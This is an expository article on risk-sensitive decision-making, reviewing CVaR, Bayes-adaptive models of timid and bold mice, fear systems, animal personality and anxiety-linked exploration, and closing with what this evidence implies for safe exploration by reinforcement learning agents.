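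Suppose a mouse gains 1 unit from a safe visit to an object and loses 20 if a predator catches it there. If the danger is 2%, a visit is worth (0.98 × 1) − (0.02 × 20) = 0.58 on average, so the mouse should go. A mouse that believes the danger is 5% values the visit at −0.05 and stays away. So does a mouse that knows the danger is 2% but gives it two and a half times its proper weight. A mouse with a fear system might correctly value the visit at 0.58 but stay away because its fear adds −0.7. All three of these mice stay in the nest, so a researcher could not tell from watching them why each one stayed.

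### Judging an option by its worst outcomes

A common way to give extra weight to bad outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which financial analysts and robotics engineers also use. CVaR is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of the possible outcomes, and the symbol α stands for that fraction. Suppose a new feeding place has ten equally likely results, measured in units of food, with a negative number for an injury:

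−10, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12

| α | Results that count | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 4 |
| 0.8 | Worst eight | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | Worst five | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | Worst two | −5 |
| 0.1 | Worst one | −10 |

If a familiar place always gives 2 units, an animal with an α of 0.8 prefers the new place, while an animal with an α of 0.5 prefers the familiar one. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α is 1.

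CVaR can also be written as a change in beliefs. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the lowest average that results from making any outcome up to 1/α times as likely as it really is. At an α of 0.2, the results −10 and 0 each become five times as likely, which leaves no room for the other eight and gives an average of −5. This resembles the maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urns, which also uses the least favourable probabilities in a range. When there is only one danger, the calculation is simple:

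danger as weighted = believed danger ÷ α, up to a maximum of 100%

At an α of 0.4, a 2% chance of danger counts as 5%. A mouse with this α therefore makes the same choice as a mouse that simply believes the chance is 5%.

### Planning for what the animal will learn

Beliefs change with experience, so a good planner has to consider what it might learn from each choice. Computer scientists model this with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner knows the odds of what each action will lead to and only has to keep track of its situation. In the Bayes-adaptive version, it doesn't know the odds, so it also keeps track of its beliefs about them and plans for how each possible result would change those beliefs.

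The earlier problem with two choices and an unknown option was a small example of Bayes-adaptive planning. The first try of the unknown option had extra value because the planner considered what to do after either a win or a loss. Such a planner therefore explores without a bonus added to its estimates. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so researchers usually have to approximate the best plan.

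CVaR can make such a planner cautious about both ambiguity and risk. Rigter and colleagues give the example of an automated taxi that sets out without information about the day's traffic. It can learn which roads are busy, but it will still sometimes meet a red light by chance. If the taxi applies CVaR to its total journey time, it avoids routes that could be very slow for either reason.

Some planners apply CVaR only to uncertainty about the odds. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a planner undervalues its options at first, but its values approach the ordinary averages as it learns. The taxi's caution about red lights, by contrast, would persist however well it learned the city.

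### Mice that meet a new object

In 2022, Korleki Akiti and colleagues let mice get used to an open arena, then placed a new object near one corner and used video to track how the mice approached or avoided it. At first, all the mice kept their noses closer to the object than their tails when they came near, which seems to be a cautious way to inspect something. Some mice later let their tails come closer than their noses, which the researchers associated with engaging with the object, but others took much longer to do this or never did.

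Akiti and colleagues also found that removing dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made mice bolder. These mice spent more time near the object and exposed their tails sooner. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, had found that dopamine in this region responded strongly to new cues, while dopamine in the ventral striatum responded only after the cues had come to signal a reward.

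Shen and Dayan fitted a Bayes-adaptive model to the behaviour of 26 mice, which they divided into three groups:

| Group | Mice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Became confident, then spent less time at the object |
| Intermediate | 5 | Became confident and kept spending about as much time there |
| Timid | 9 | Never became confident |

In the model, a mouse moves between a safe nest and the object. It chooses a cautious or a confident approach and stays for two, three or four steps. A confident approach yields more information but makes the mouse less likely to escape if a predator detects it. The arena contained no predator, so the danger exists only in the mouse's beliefs.

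The hazard prior is the mouse's belief about the danger before its first visit. The mouse assumes that danger grows the longer it stays and resets when it returns to the nest. This explains why mice make repeated visits instead of a single long visit. Each safe visit lowers the mouse's estimate of the danger, at a rate that depends on how firmly it held its original belief.

Suppose two mice expect a predator to detect them on 20% of short visits. The first mouse's belief is as weak as if it had seen 1 detection in 5 visits, and the second's is as firm as if it had seen 20 in 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 1 ÷ 15, or 6.7%, while the second's falls only to 20 ÷ 110, or 18.2%. The second mouse would need 200 safe visits to reach 6.7%.

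The model also rewards the mouse for approaching the object to gather information. This reward works like a store of curiosity that runs down while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is in the nest, as if the mouse thought the object might have changed. The mouse goes back almost at once if the store is full, but if it has run low, the mouse waits until its curiosity outweighs the danger again. The model uses CVaR to set how much weight the mouse gives to being caught.

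### How a timid mouse avoids the evidence

A timid mouse makes only short visits, so it learns little about the danger of longer ones. Suppose the mouse with the firm belief also thinks that a third step at the object would add a 50% chance of detection if it had escaped notice until then. It puts the danger of a three-step visit at

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.50) = 60%

After ten safe two-step visits, the mouse's estimate of the danger of a three-step visit falls only to 0.182 + (0.818 × 0.50) = 59%. Even if it came to see two-step visits as perfectly safe, its estimate for the longer visit would still be 50%, because it can learn more about the third step only by taking it.

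Meanwhile, the object comes to seem slightly less dangerous but much less interesting, so the mouse visits it less often. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. It is a version of the pessimist's trap in which the animal keeps exploring, but never in the way that would correct its mistake. Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, though this might take a very long time, and Akiti's experiment ended too soon to show whether they do.

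In one respect, the trap is harder to escape than the one in the bandit problem, because the mouse's experience seems to support its caution. The mouse has survived all of its many short visits, as it would expect if short visits were fairly safe and long ones deadly.

### Why the mice cannot separate belief from risk aversion

The fitted values suggest that timid mice had firmer beliefs in danger, expected longer visits to be more dangerous and gave more weight to bad outcomes. But these explanations were hard to tell apart, because the model fitted a timid mouse's behaviour about equally well if the mouse expected more danger and had a higher α, or if it expected less danger and had a lower α.

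Shen and Dayan could set α to 1 for every mouse and fit the full range of behaviour equally well by varying the hazard prior. They could not fit it by varying only α, because α cannot make the third step frightening to one mouse and the fourth step frightening to another. The model therefore needs different beliefs for different mice, but the mice may still have differed in their attitude to risk. The hazard prior could be adjusted far more flexibly to match each mouse because it has six free parameters, while α is only one.

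The experiment also could not separate the two because there was no predator. As a mouse learns this, its estimate of the danger approaches zero, and so does that estimate divided by any fixed α. If some danger remained, a mouse with a low α would stay more cautious than the danger warranted even after it had learned the odds.

Of nine mice that met a familiar object in the arena, eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. In the fitted model, the nine had weaker beliefs in danger and less curiosity than brave mice that met a new object, as expected. But they also had a higher α, the parameter for attitude to risk. If α is a lasting trait, seeing an object beforehand should not change it, so some of the difference in α may reflect the mice's beliefs rather than their attitude to risk.

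In Akiti and colleagues' earlier account, mice learn by trial and error, without planning, how threatening the object is. They differ because they start with different expectations based on similar objects. Shen and Dayan's model explains more of the details, such as why brave mice make longer visits once they become confident and why timid mice keep coming back, but it cannot explain why a few mice later shortened their visits. A reviewer of their paper called the mental states in the model only a hypothesis, since many other mental states could produce such simple behaviour.

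### Caution that looks like habit

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, looked for the same kind of risk aversion in people. They reanalysed the choices of 792 participants in the two-step task, which Brands and colleagues also used to study exploration. Each participant made 200 pairs of choices. They compared a model that used average values with one that used CVaR.

The CVaR model fitted slightly better on average after a penalty for its extra parameters, but it was the better model for only 40.2% of participants. Many of these people had an α below 0.2, meaning they judged options by less than the worst fifth of what they thought possible. This is strong caution for a game with tiny stakes. Because the model applied CVaR to uncertainty about the chances of reward, the result could reflect ambiguity aversion as much as risk aversion.

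In restless bandits, a habit of repeating choices can look like a dislike of uncertainty. Gagne and Dayan showed that a dislike of uncertainty can also look like habit. In their simulation, option A stopped giving rewards after the seventh trial, while the learner knew little about option B. A risk-neutral learner (α = 1) switched to B on trial 10, and more risk-averse learners, with lower values of α, switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. A model without CVaR would attribute this delay to habit or slow learning. The real data still showed evidence of habit, because the CVaR model fitted them worse when the researchers removed the tendency to repeat choices.

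### Setting the level of caution once or at every step

When a decision has several stages, the point at which the chooser applies CVaR matters. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, a player with an α of 0.1 has a 90% chance of winning 2. Otherwise, the player must choose between getting 0 for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2.

At the start, the better plan is to take the gamble if it comes up, because the worst tenth of outcomes then averages 0.7, compared with 0 for the other plan. But if the player reaches the gamble and recalculates, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes contains only the loss of 2, so the player takes the certain 0 instead. The player abandons the original plan without having learned anything unexpected.

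One way to prevent this is precommitted CVaR, in which the player judges the whole plan from the start and adjusts α along the way. The player who reaches the gamble has already had the bad luck that α was meant to cover, so α rises to 1 and the player goes ahead. Another way is nested CVaR, in which the player applies the same α at every stage, knowing that they will do so again later. Shen and Dayan used nested CVaR to model the mice.

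Nested CVaR can give very unlikely losses a lot of weight. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a player with an α of 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. They also simulated agents that could walk to a goal worth 3 but might slip into a lava pit on the way and lose 15. At an α of 0.18, the precommitted agent always headed for the goal, while the nested agent quit at the start and took a loss of 2.

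In *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022), Gagne and Dayan used CVaR to explain worry as well as avoidance. Someone who judges plans by their worst outcomes has a reason to keep imagining those outcomes and looking for ways to prevent them. On this view, worry is planning that continues because the planner never finds a way to make the worst case acceptable. The two-step results don't test this explanation, since they concern choices in a game, not what people think about between choices. Exploratory analyses in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* tentatively linked chronic worry to persisting with avoidance after it was no longer the goal, but not to planning how to avoid punishment.

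### Two kinds of caution with a balloon

Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than precommitted CVaR. In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) simulated a simple version of the balloon game in which every pump has the same chance of bursting the balloon. A precommitted player stopped earlier than a nested one with the same starting α, unless α was 1.

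Suppose each pump adds 1 unit and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, and α starts at 0.55. The nested player acts as if every pump had a 10% ÷ 0.55, or about 18%, chance of bursting it. With four units in the balloon, another pump is worth 0.82 × 5 = 4.1, so the player continues. With five, it is worth 0.82 × 6 = 4.9, so the player stops.

The precommitted player plans only three pumps. Each time the balloon survives, the player has been lucky, so α falls to allow for bad luck still to come, and the player becomes more cautious. It drops to 0.50 after one pump, 0.44 after two and 0.38 after three. In the earlier gamble, α rose because the player had already been unlucky.

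Players who do not know how often balloons burst also have to learn from one balloon to the next. Sui and colleagues simulated blocks of five balloons with up to eight pumps each, and found that the value of exploring depended on both α and the player's starting beliefs. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, which describes an earlier stage of the project, reports that simulated players generally approached the best policy for their α, but more risk-averse players did so more slowly.

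A person who stops pumping early might therefore have a low α, apply a moderate α in the precommitted way, or expect balloons to burst easily. The simulations show that these explanations are possible, but Sui and colleagues had not yet fitted the models to people's choices.

### A separate fear system

Expecting harm and using CVaR both change how much an option seems worth. Fear may also affect behaviour more directly. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) reviews evidence that the threat of future punishment makes people hold back from acting, while a threat that is already present makes them act to escape. These automatic tendencies, which psychologists call Pavlovian, save time but lead to mistakes when the safe response is to act and fear makes people hold still.

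Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built a model with a fear system of this kind alongside ordinary learning from rewards and punishments:

tendency to choose an action = (1 − ω) × learned value of the action + ω × fear response

The fear response favours withdrawal, and it is stronger where the agent expects more punishment. The weight on fear, ω, rises with outcome uncertainty, measured by the average size of recent surprises. In the main simulation, ω was 6.5 times this average, up to a maximum of 1. Average surprises of 0.02 and 0.1 therefore give weights of 0.13 and 0.65.

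The researchers tested the model in a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, stepping on a painful square lost 0.1, and one move in ten went wrong by chance. Across 1,000 attempts, they measured safety by the total pain and efficiency by the total steps to the goal.

Raising a fixed ω to 0.5 reduced the pain but made the agent take more steps. At 0.9, the agent's fear made the goal hard to find, and it did badly on both pain and steps. With a changing ω, the agent had almost as little pain as with a fixed ω of 0.5 but took far fewer steps. Its fear was strongest early on and weakened as it learned. ω settled at 0.42 instead of zero because some moves kept going wrong.

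A strong, constant fear also kept agents from learning about better options. One maze had a reward of 0.1 points on one side and 1 point on the other, but the larger reward lay beyond painful squares that subtracted at least 0.5 points. An agent without fear went to each side about equally often. The more fearful an agent was, the more often it chose the small reward and the less it learned about the route to the large one. Like the timid mice, fearful agents avoided the experience that would have changed their behaviour, although the pain in the maze was real.

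The model does not fully explain neophobia. A mouse that has never been hurt near an object has not learned to expect punishment there, so it has no fear for ω to strengthen. The model would need to include some fear from the start, which Mahajan and colleagues suggest evolution might supply. They point to evidence that the tail of the striatum makes mice avoid new and threatening things.

### Testing the fear system with 28 people

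Mahajan and colleagues also tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and changed colour, and participants had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull their hand back. The wrong response was more likely to bring a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, shocks came 50% of the time in the first half, whatever people did. In the second half, the correct response prevented the shock 80% of the time.

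If fear depends on uncertainty, it should have affected people more in the first half. Participants learned the task, receiving about 89 shocks on average instead of the 120 expected by chance. But direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of fear. The evidence came from comparing models, where one with a changing ω fitted the data better than one with a fixed ω, with or without reaction times included.

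This is weak support for the theory. The largest improvement in fit came from adding a constant preference for one response, which for most people was touching the jellyfish. Uncertainty fell throughout the experiment, so practice, tiredness or getting used to the shocks could have produced the same trend. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable. They also accept that a single learning system that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, and they did not compare their model with one based on CVaR or pessimistic beliefs.

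### What would tell the explanations apart

The equations predict different behaviour in some situations:

| Situation | Expecting harm | CVaR | Fear system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has learned that a small danger remains | Only as much caution as the danger warrants | Extra caution remains | Caution fades as outcomes become predictable |
| All gains and losses double | No change | No change | More withdrawal |
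| More choices remain | Accepts more danger to learn | Depends on when the chooser applies α | No direct change |
| Withdrawing is more dangerous than approaching | Approaches | Approaches | Sometimes withdraws by mistake |

Doubling every gain and loss doubles both the ordinary average and CVaR, so the best option stays the same. In Mahajan's model, it also doubles the surprises, which raises ω unless ω is already at its maximum. Increasing only the losses would be a less useful test for telling the three models apart, because they all predict more caution.

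In the earlier example with a deadly unknown option, the highest acceptable chance of death was 7.7% with two choices left and 10% with three. A pessimist who believes the chance of death is 9% should therefore explore with three choices left but not with two. The fear system has no term for the number of choices left, so changing that number alone would not affect it.

An experiment could combine these tests by adapting the jellyfish task. Some kinds of jellyfish would never give a shock, and others would give one on 3% of touches. Participants would first have to touch every kind many times, so that nobody could avoid the evidence. Shen and Dayan expect such forced exposure to speed up learning in mice. Participants would then estimate the danger of each kind and choose freely which to touch.

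With the payoffs from the mouse example, a touch with a 3% chance of danger is worth 0.37 on average. Someone who had held back only because they expected more danger should now touch both kinds. Someone with an α of 0.4 would weight the 3% as 7.5%, value the touch at −0.575 and still avoid it.

A person who simply hates shocks would avoid it too, so the experiment would also need to include higher chances of a shock. At an α of 0.4, a 40% chance and a 60% chance both count as certain under CVaR, so a person who follows CVaR would have no preference between them, while a person who simply hates shocks would clearly prefer 40%.

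To test for a separate fear system, the researchers could make touching some jellyfish the only way to prevent a shock. People who expect harm or dwell on the worst outcome should then touch them, but a separate fear system should make some of these people hesitate or pull back. The researchers could also make the outcomes more predictable over time for half the participants and less predictable for the rest. If uncertainty strengthens fear, mistaken withdrawals should increase in the second group, even though both groups have had the same amount of practice.

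## Boldness, shyness and anxiety

The models of brave and timid mice describe how each mouse behaved with one object in one arena. A timid mouse might behave differently a month later or near another object. *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* (Réale, Reader and colleagues, 2007) defines animal personality as behavioural differences between individuals that are consistent over time or across situations. An animal's behaviour can still change under this definition. If every bird in a group becomes bolder with age, but the boldest chick grows into the boldest adult, the birds have personalities.

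Réale and colleagues distinguish boldness, an animal's reaction to a risky situation that is not new, from exploration, its reaction to a new one. A squirrel that returns to its usual feeder soon after a cat has passed is bold, while one that quickly looks into every corner of a strange, empty shed is exploratory. The two traits are hard to separate in practice, because the squirrel doesn't know that the shed is safe. Some researchers merge them. *Male great tits assort by personality during the breeding season*, for example, ranks birds from shy to bold by how they behave in an unfamiliar room.

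### Great tits in good and bad winters

Niels Dingemanse, Christiaan Both and colleagues studied exploration in wild great tits in the Netherlands. They caught each bird, kept it overnight and let it into a room with five artificial trees the next morning. They scored it by the number of flights and hops it made in the first two minutes. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* puts the repeatability of this kind of test (the share of variation due to lasting differences between birds) at about 0.40 in western European great tits.

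A bird that moves quickly around a new room does not necessarily gather more information. Van Overveld and Matthysen (2013), in *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, emptied feeders used by wild birds. In summer, young birds that explored the room quickly returned to check the empty feeders less often than slow explorers did, though there was no such difference in winter. Checking a feeder that may have been refilled is closer to directed exploration than hopping between artificial trees in a room.

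Dingemanse and colleagues then recorded which birds survived from one breeding season to the next:

| Winter | Males that survived better | Females that survived better |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000, few beech nuts | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |
| 2000–01, many beech nuts | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |
| 2001–02, few beech nuts | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |

Fast explorers are also more aggressive, which may explain the pattern. Males dominate females at feeding places, so females may need aggression most when food is short. After a rich winter, more birds survive to compete for territories in spring, so aggression may help males more. However, this explanation is based on only one rich winter, so something else unusual about that year could have reversed the pattern.

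### How both types can persist

Suppose bold birds multiply by 1.5 after a poor winter and by 0.7 after a rich one, and shy birds do the reverse. If the two kinds of winter are equally common, both types grow by about 2% a year in the long run and neither displaces the other. But if 60% of winters are poor, bold birds multiply by about 1.11 a year in the long run and shy birds by about 0.95. Starting from equal numbers, bold birds would outnumber shy ones by about 2,000 to 1 after 50 years. Changing conditions slow the loss of the less successful type, but they preserve both types only if each type's good and bad years balance almost exactly.

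Fast and slow explorers are more likely to coexist when selection acts in opposite directions on males and females. This happened every year in the great tits, so a gene for fast exploration would help a bird's sons when it harmed its daughters, and vice versa.

A type can also do better when it is rare. Suppose a shy bird always raises 2 young. Bold birds fight one another over food, so each raises 3 − 2p, where p is the share of bold birds in the population. Bold birds then become more common when they make up less than half the population and less common when they make up more, so neither type disappears. If a run of poor winters increases the 3 to 3.4, the stable share of bold birds rises from 50% to 70%, and it falls back when the winters improve.

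Conditions can also differ between places. Réale and colleagues describe a desert spider that is bold and aggressive in dry areas, where food is scarce, and shy beside streams, where food is plentiful but birds hunt it. The difference is partly genetic, and experiments that moved spiders between habitats indicated that natural selection had produced it. Still, Mouchet notes in a doctoral thesis that few studies have tested whether varying selection maintains personality differences, and their results are mixed.

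### Do bold animals die younger?

Boldness might simply trade a longer life for more offspring each year. If a bold animal raises 3 young a year and has a 50% chance of surviving each year, it breeds twice on average and raises 6 young. A shy animal that raises 2 a year and has a two-thirds chance of surviving each year breeds three times on average and also raises 6.

Smith and Blumstein (2008), in *Fitness consequences of personality*, combined the published studies and found that bolder animals had more reproductive success, especially males, but survived less well. More exploratory animals survived better.

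In *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (2020), Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä found no overall reduction in survival among animals that took more risks. They obtained the original data for most of the studies and calculated 125 correlations between risk-taking and survival in 24 species. The average correlation was 0.07, with a credible interval from −0.11 to 0.20. Animals that took more risks lived slightly longer in the wild (0.16), but there was no clear link in the laboratory (−0.04). Behaviour accounted for about 4.4% of the variation in survival, but the direction of the effect differed between studies.

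Moiron and colleagues say that the two analyses are not comparable. Smith and Blumstein used animals' behaviour as measured, which mixes lasting tendencies with passing states such as hunger. Moiron and colleagues used repeated tests to isolate the lasting part. But this difference alone is unlikely to turn a cost into no cost. For animals tested only once, Moiron and colleagues used the relation

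measured correlation = lasting correlation × √repeatability

With a repeatability of 0.40, a correlation of −0.20 between the lasting trait and survival would appear as −0.13. Temporary states weaken the observed correlation but do not change its sign, unless the state itself affects survival, as severe hunger might.

A more likely reason for the disagreement is that Moiron and colleagues counted boldness, exploration, activity and aggression all as risky behaviour. If boldness shortens life and exploration lengthens it, as Smith and Blumstein found, the two effects would partly cancel out in a combined average. The studies also covered different animals. Moiron and colleagues' data from the wild came almost entirely from birds and small mammals. Taking risks may help these animals live longer by getting them more food, or animals already in good condition may take more risks.

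Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022) tested boldness alone in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, measuring how soon wild birds resumed feeding after a disturbance. The birds differed consistently, but the differences did not predict which ones survived the year. Moiron and colleagues looked only at survival, so their results do not contradict the finding that bold animals have more offspring.

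### Anxiety and exploration in people

Researchers have long treated reduced exploration as a sign of anxiety in laboratory animals, such as when a rat keeps to the walls of an open box. Drugs that relieve anxiety lead the rat to enter the middle. People with agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave, also tend to stay near the edge of an open space. But someone who avoids the middle of a field might still be willing to try an unfamiliar slot machine.

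Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, tested this online with 501 people and then another 484. Participants played 30 rounds of ten choices between two slot machines. Labels showed whether each machine was "stable", with a fixed average payout, or "fluctuating", with an average that drifted. A player knows less about what a fluctuating machine currently pays, so directed exploration should favour it when the other machine is stable.

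When a stable and a fluctuating machine looked equally good, the fitted curves imply that people chose the fluctuating one only slightly more often, about 51% of the time in both experiments.

Participants also filled in questionnaires, whose answers the researchers sorted into four factors. One was bodily (or somatic) anxiety, such as trembling, sweating and a pounding heart. Another was cognitive anxiety, such as worrying and brooding. The other two were a lack of positive feelings, which Fan and colleagues call negative affect, and low self-esteem. The table shows the average weight people gave to a difference in uncertainty, and how much that weight changed for someone one standard deviation more anxious than average:

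| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on uncertainty | 0.137 | 0.209 |
| Change with more bodily anxiety | −0.070 | −0.050 |
| Change with more cognitive anxiety | −0.010 | −0.005 |

More bodily anxiety cut the exploration bonus by about half in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second, while cognitive anxiety made no clear difference. People with more bodily anxiety also more reliably chose the machine that seemed better.

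The evidence for the smaller bonus was modest in each experiment (p = 0.034 and 0.032). Fan and colleagues tested four factors against three kinds of exploration without correcting for the number of tests. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 46% of the time. The effect replicated in a new sample, which makes it more credible, but negative affect was associated with more directed exploration only in the first experiment.

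In the second experiment, participants also predicted what each machine would pay next and rated their confidence. In people with more bodily anxiety, these ratings less accurately reflected the difference in uncertainty between the machines. These people may have explored less because they did not notice which machine they knew less about, rather than because they feared it. Participants gave the ratings only at the end of each round, so the researchers could not connect them to particular choices.

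Other studies have found different results. Aberg, Toren and Paz (2022) found more directed exploration in more anxious people, while Zaller, Zorowitz and Niv (2021) found no link between worry and information seeking in the Horizon task. Fan and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the questionnaires measure different things, with a common one measuring mostly negative affect and another mostly worry. That is plausible, but their own result for negative affect did not replicate, so it cannot firmly explain why some studies found more exploration.

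### Three tasks, six weeks apart

If anxious people explore less in general, a person's tendency to explore should be fairly stable over time and show up in more than one game. Witte and colleagues tested both predictions. In the first session, 236 people gave usable data on three games (the Horizon task, a two-armed bandit and a restless bandit), three memory tests and five questionnaires. Six weeks later, 175 of them did so again.

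| Task | Directed exploration, first session | Second session | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Restless bandit | −0.41 | −0.47 | 0.51 |

The scales differ between tasks, so only the signs are comparable. A reliability of 1 would mean the differences between people stayed exactly the same over the six weeks. Most of the questionnaires had reliabilities above 0.75. A simple count of how often people switched machines had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, higher than any of the fitted measures.

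The positive result in the Horizon task also depended on using the short games as a baseline. When Witte and colleagues looked at long games alone, the bonus was 0.32 in the first session and −0.15 in the second, which was not clearly different from zero. People mostly avoided the lesser-known machine in short games and stopped avoiding it in long ones.

People who explored more in one task did not reliably do so in another. The correlation was 0.39 between the two bandits, but only 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon task and each bandit. Witte and colleagues then used a statistical model to extract what the tasks had in common. They found a factor for following estimated value, which was stable over the six weeks (0.78). A model that also included a factor for directed exploration worked only with the second session's data. Neither factor was significantly related to anxiety and depression,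 to mood, or to how curious and exploratory people said they were.

Both factors correlated with working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind (0.37 for following value and 0.16 for directed exploration). More anxious and depressed people had somewhat poorer working memory (−0.24), so memory could create an apparent link between anxiety and exploration. But if memory were the only connection, anxiety and directed exploration would correlate at only about −0.24 × 0.16 = −0.04. Memory also cannot easily explain why Fan and colleagues' participants with more bodily anxiety followed value more closely, since people with poorer memory tended to follow it less.

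### What is left of the link with anxiety

Witte and colleagues' results do not refute Fan and colleagues' finding. Witte's team combined bodily anxiety, cognitive anxiety and depression into one factor, which could hide an effect of bodily anxiety alone. They also did not label the machines in the two-armed bandit, so players had to work out which ones were changing.

Their sample was also small for this purpose. If the true correlation between bodily anxiety and directed exploration were −0.20, reliabilities of 0.51 for the task and 0.80 for the questionnaire would reduce the observed correlation to about −0.13. A study of 175 people would detect a correlation of that size only about 39% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 480 people, about as many as in each of Fan and colleagues' experiments.

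The evidence therefore supports the claim that people with more bodily anxiety are slightly less drawn to the uncertain machine in one particular game, but not the broader claim that anxious people explore less. Fan and colleagues' participants came from the general population, so the effect might differ in people with an anxiety disorder. The smaller uncertainty bonus may not be a mistake, because a larger one did not increase winnings when Witte and colleagues simulated players with the payouts from Fan and colleagues' game.

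### How avoidance keeps fear alive

Outside the laboratory, avoidance can do more harm by keeping people in the pessimist's trap. Suppose a man's heart pounds in supermarkets, and he is 80% sure that he has a condition that would make him faint half the time if he stayed. He always leaves at once and never faints. This teaches him nothing, because he would expect to be fine after leaving whether or not he had the condition. If he stayed five times without fainting, his belief should fall to

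(0.8 × 0.5⁵) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5⁵ + 0.2) = 11%

An experiment by Peter Lovibond and colleagues (2009) showed this effect in people. Participants learned that a signal came before an electric shock and that they could prevent the shock by pressing a button. The researchers then stopped the shocks. Participants who could still press the button kept expecting a shock if they didn't press it, while those without the button learned that the signal had become harmless. Participants did not have to be unusually anxious for this to happen.

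Fan and colleagues propose that reduced exploration could contribute to anxiety in a similar way. In a changing world, a neglected option grows more uncertain, so someone who dislikes uncertainty would avoid that option even more. Their results support this only partly, because most participants with high bodily anxiety had a smaller exploration bonus rather than an uncertainty penalty. By the fitted weights, the bonus would turn negative only for someone about two standard deviations above the average in bodily anxiety in the first experiment, and about four in the second. With a small positive bonus, growing uncertainty still makes a neglected option more attractive, but more slowly. To find out whether low exploration leads to anxiety, researchers would have to measure exploration first and then follow the same people for months or years, using a more reliable task than the present ones.

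## What the evidence implies for optimistic exploration in artificial agents

A man who always leaves the supermarket never finds out that it is safe, and a computer program that never tries unfamiliar actions cannot find out whether they are better. Engineers therefore often give an exploration bonus to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards. The behaviour of animals suggests an argument that this could be safe:

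1. People and animals act as if uncertainty or novelty carried a bonus.
2. Most of them survive.
3. Neophobia, specific fears and learning from others limit the danger.
4. Engineers could build similar limits into an artificial agent.

If so, an agent could explore optimistically without doing much harm.

### What the survival of animals does not show

Most of the evidence for an exploration bonus comes from games in which a bad choice means losing a few points or a little juice. When a low score could end the round, people mostly chose options that were likely to be safe. So the experiments don't show that animals keep the bonus when exploring could kill them, which is the case that matters most for a dangerous machine.

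Biologists also mostly observe animals that are still alive, which can make a deadly habit look harmless. Even if they counted every death, the success of explorers in nature would not show that exploration is safe enough for artificial agents. Selection can favour explorers when half of them die young, and nobody would accept that failure rate in a surgical robot. Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so their failures may come all at once, like the deaths in a bad year.

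Inherited fears protect animals mainly from dangers their ancestors faced. Galápagos iguanas fled too late from cats and dogs. A list of forbidden actions could fail in the same way if an agent meets or creates a hazard its designers never imagined.

Finally, a reckless animal usually endangers itself, whereas an artificial agent's mistakes may harm other people. In the example with two choices, exploring was worth 0.083, and it was worthwhile if the explorer's chance of dying was below 7.7%. If exploring instead endangers something worth 1,000 to a bystander, the chance of destroying it must be below about 0.008% for exploring to be worthwhile overall. An agent that counts only its own rewards would explore no matter how high that chance was.

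Engineers may still be able to build good limits, but they need evidence about the limits themselves. The survival of animals is not enough.

### Mice and agents in the same maze

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with reinforcement learning agents. The thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena to reach water while a robot predator chased them and blasted them with air if it caught them. In a simulated version, an agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the predator caught it.

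The mice reached the water without capture 86% of the time and the standard agent about 80% of the time, but they behaved differently. Mice visited 77% of the arena, and about 70% of their paths followed the walls. The agent visited 21% and never followed the walls. Mice avoided the robot after a single blast, while agents usually needed several.

Han and colleagues say the agents lacked an instinct for self-preservation. The scoring may explain much of this. The standard agent took about 7 steps per trial and the mice about 14. At 1 point for success and −1 for capture, an 80% success rate is worth 0.60 on average and an 86% rate 0.72. If an agent values a result 3% less for each step of delay, the direct route is worth 0.60 × 0.97⁷ = 0.48 and the careful one 0.72 × 0.97¹⁴ = 0.47, so the agent has no reason to be more careful.

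The researchers then made two changes. They multiplied the penalties in the agent's remembered bad experiences by 200, and they lowered the value of situations in which the agent's possible actions differed greatly in value:

| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Paths that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
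| Average steps per trial | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

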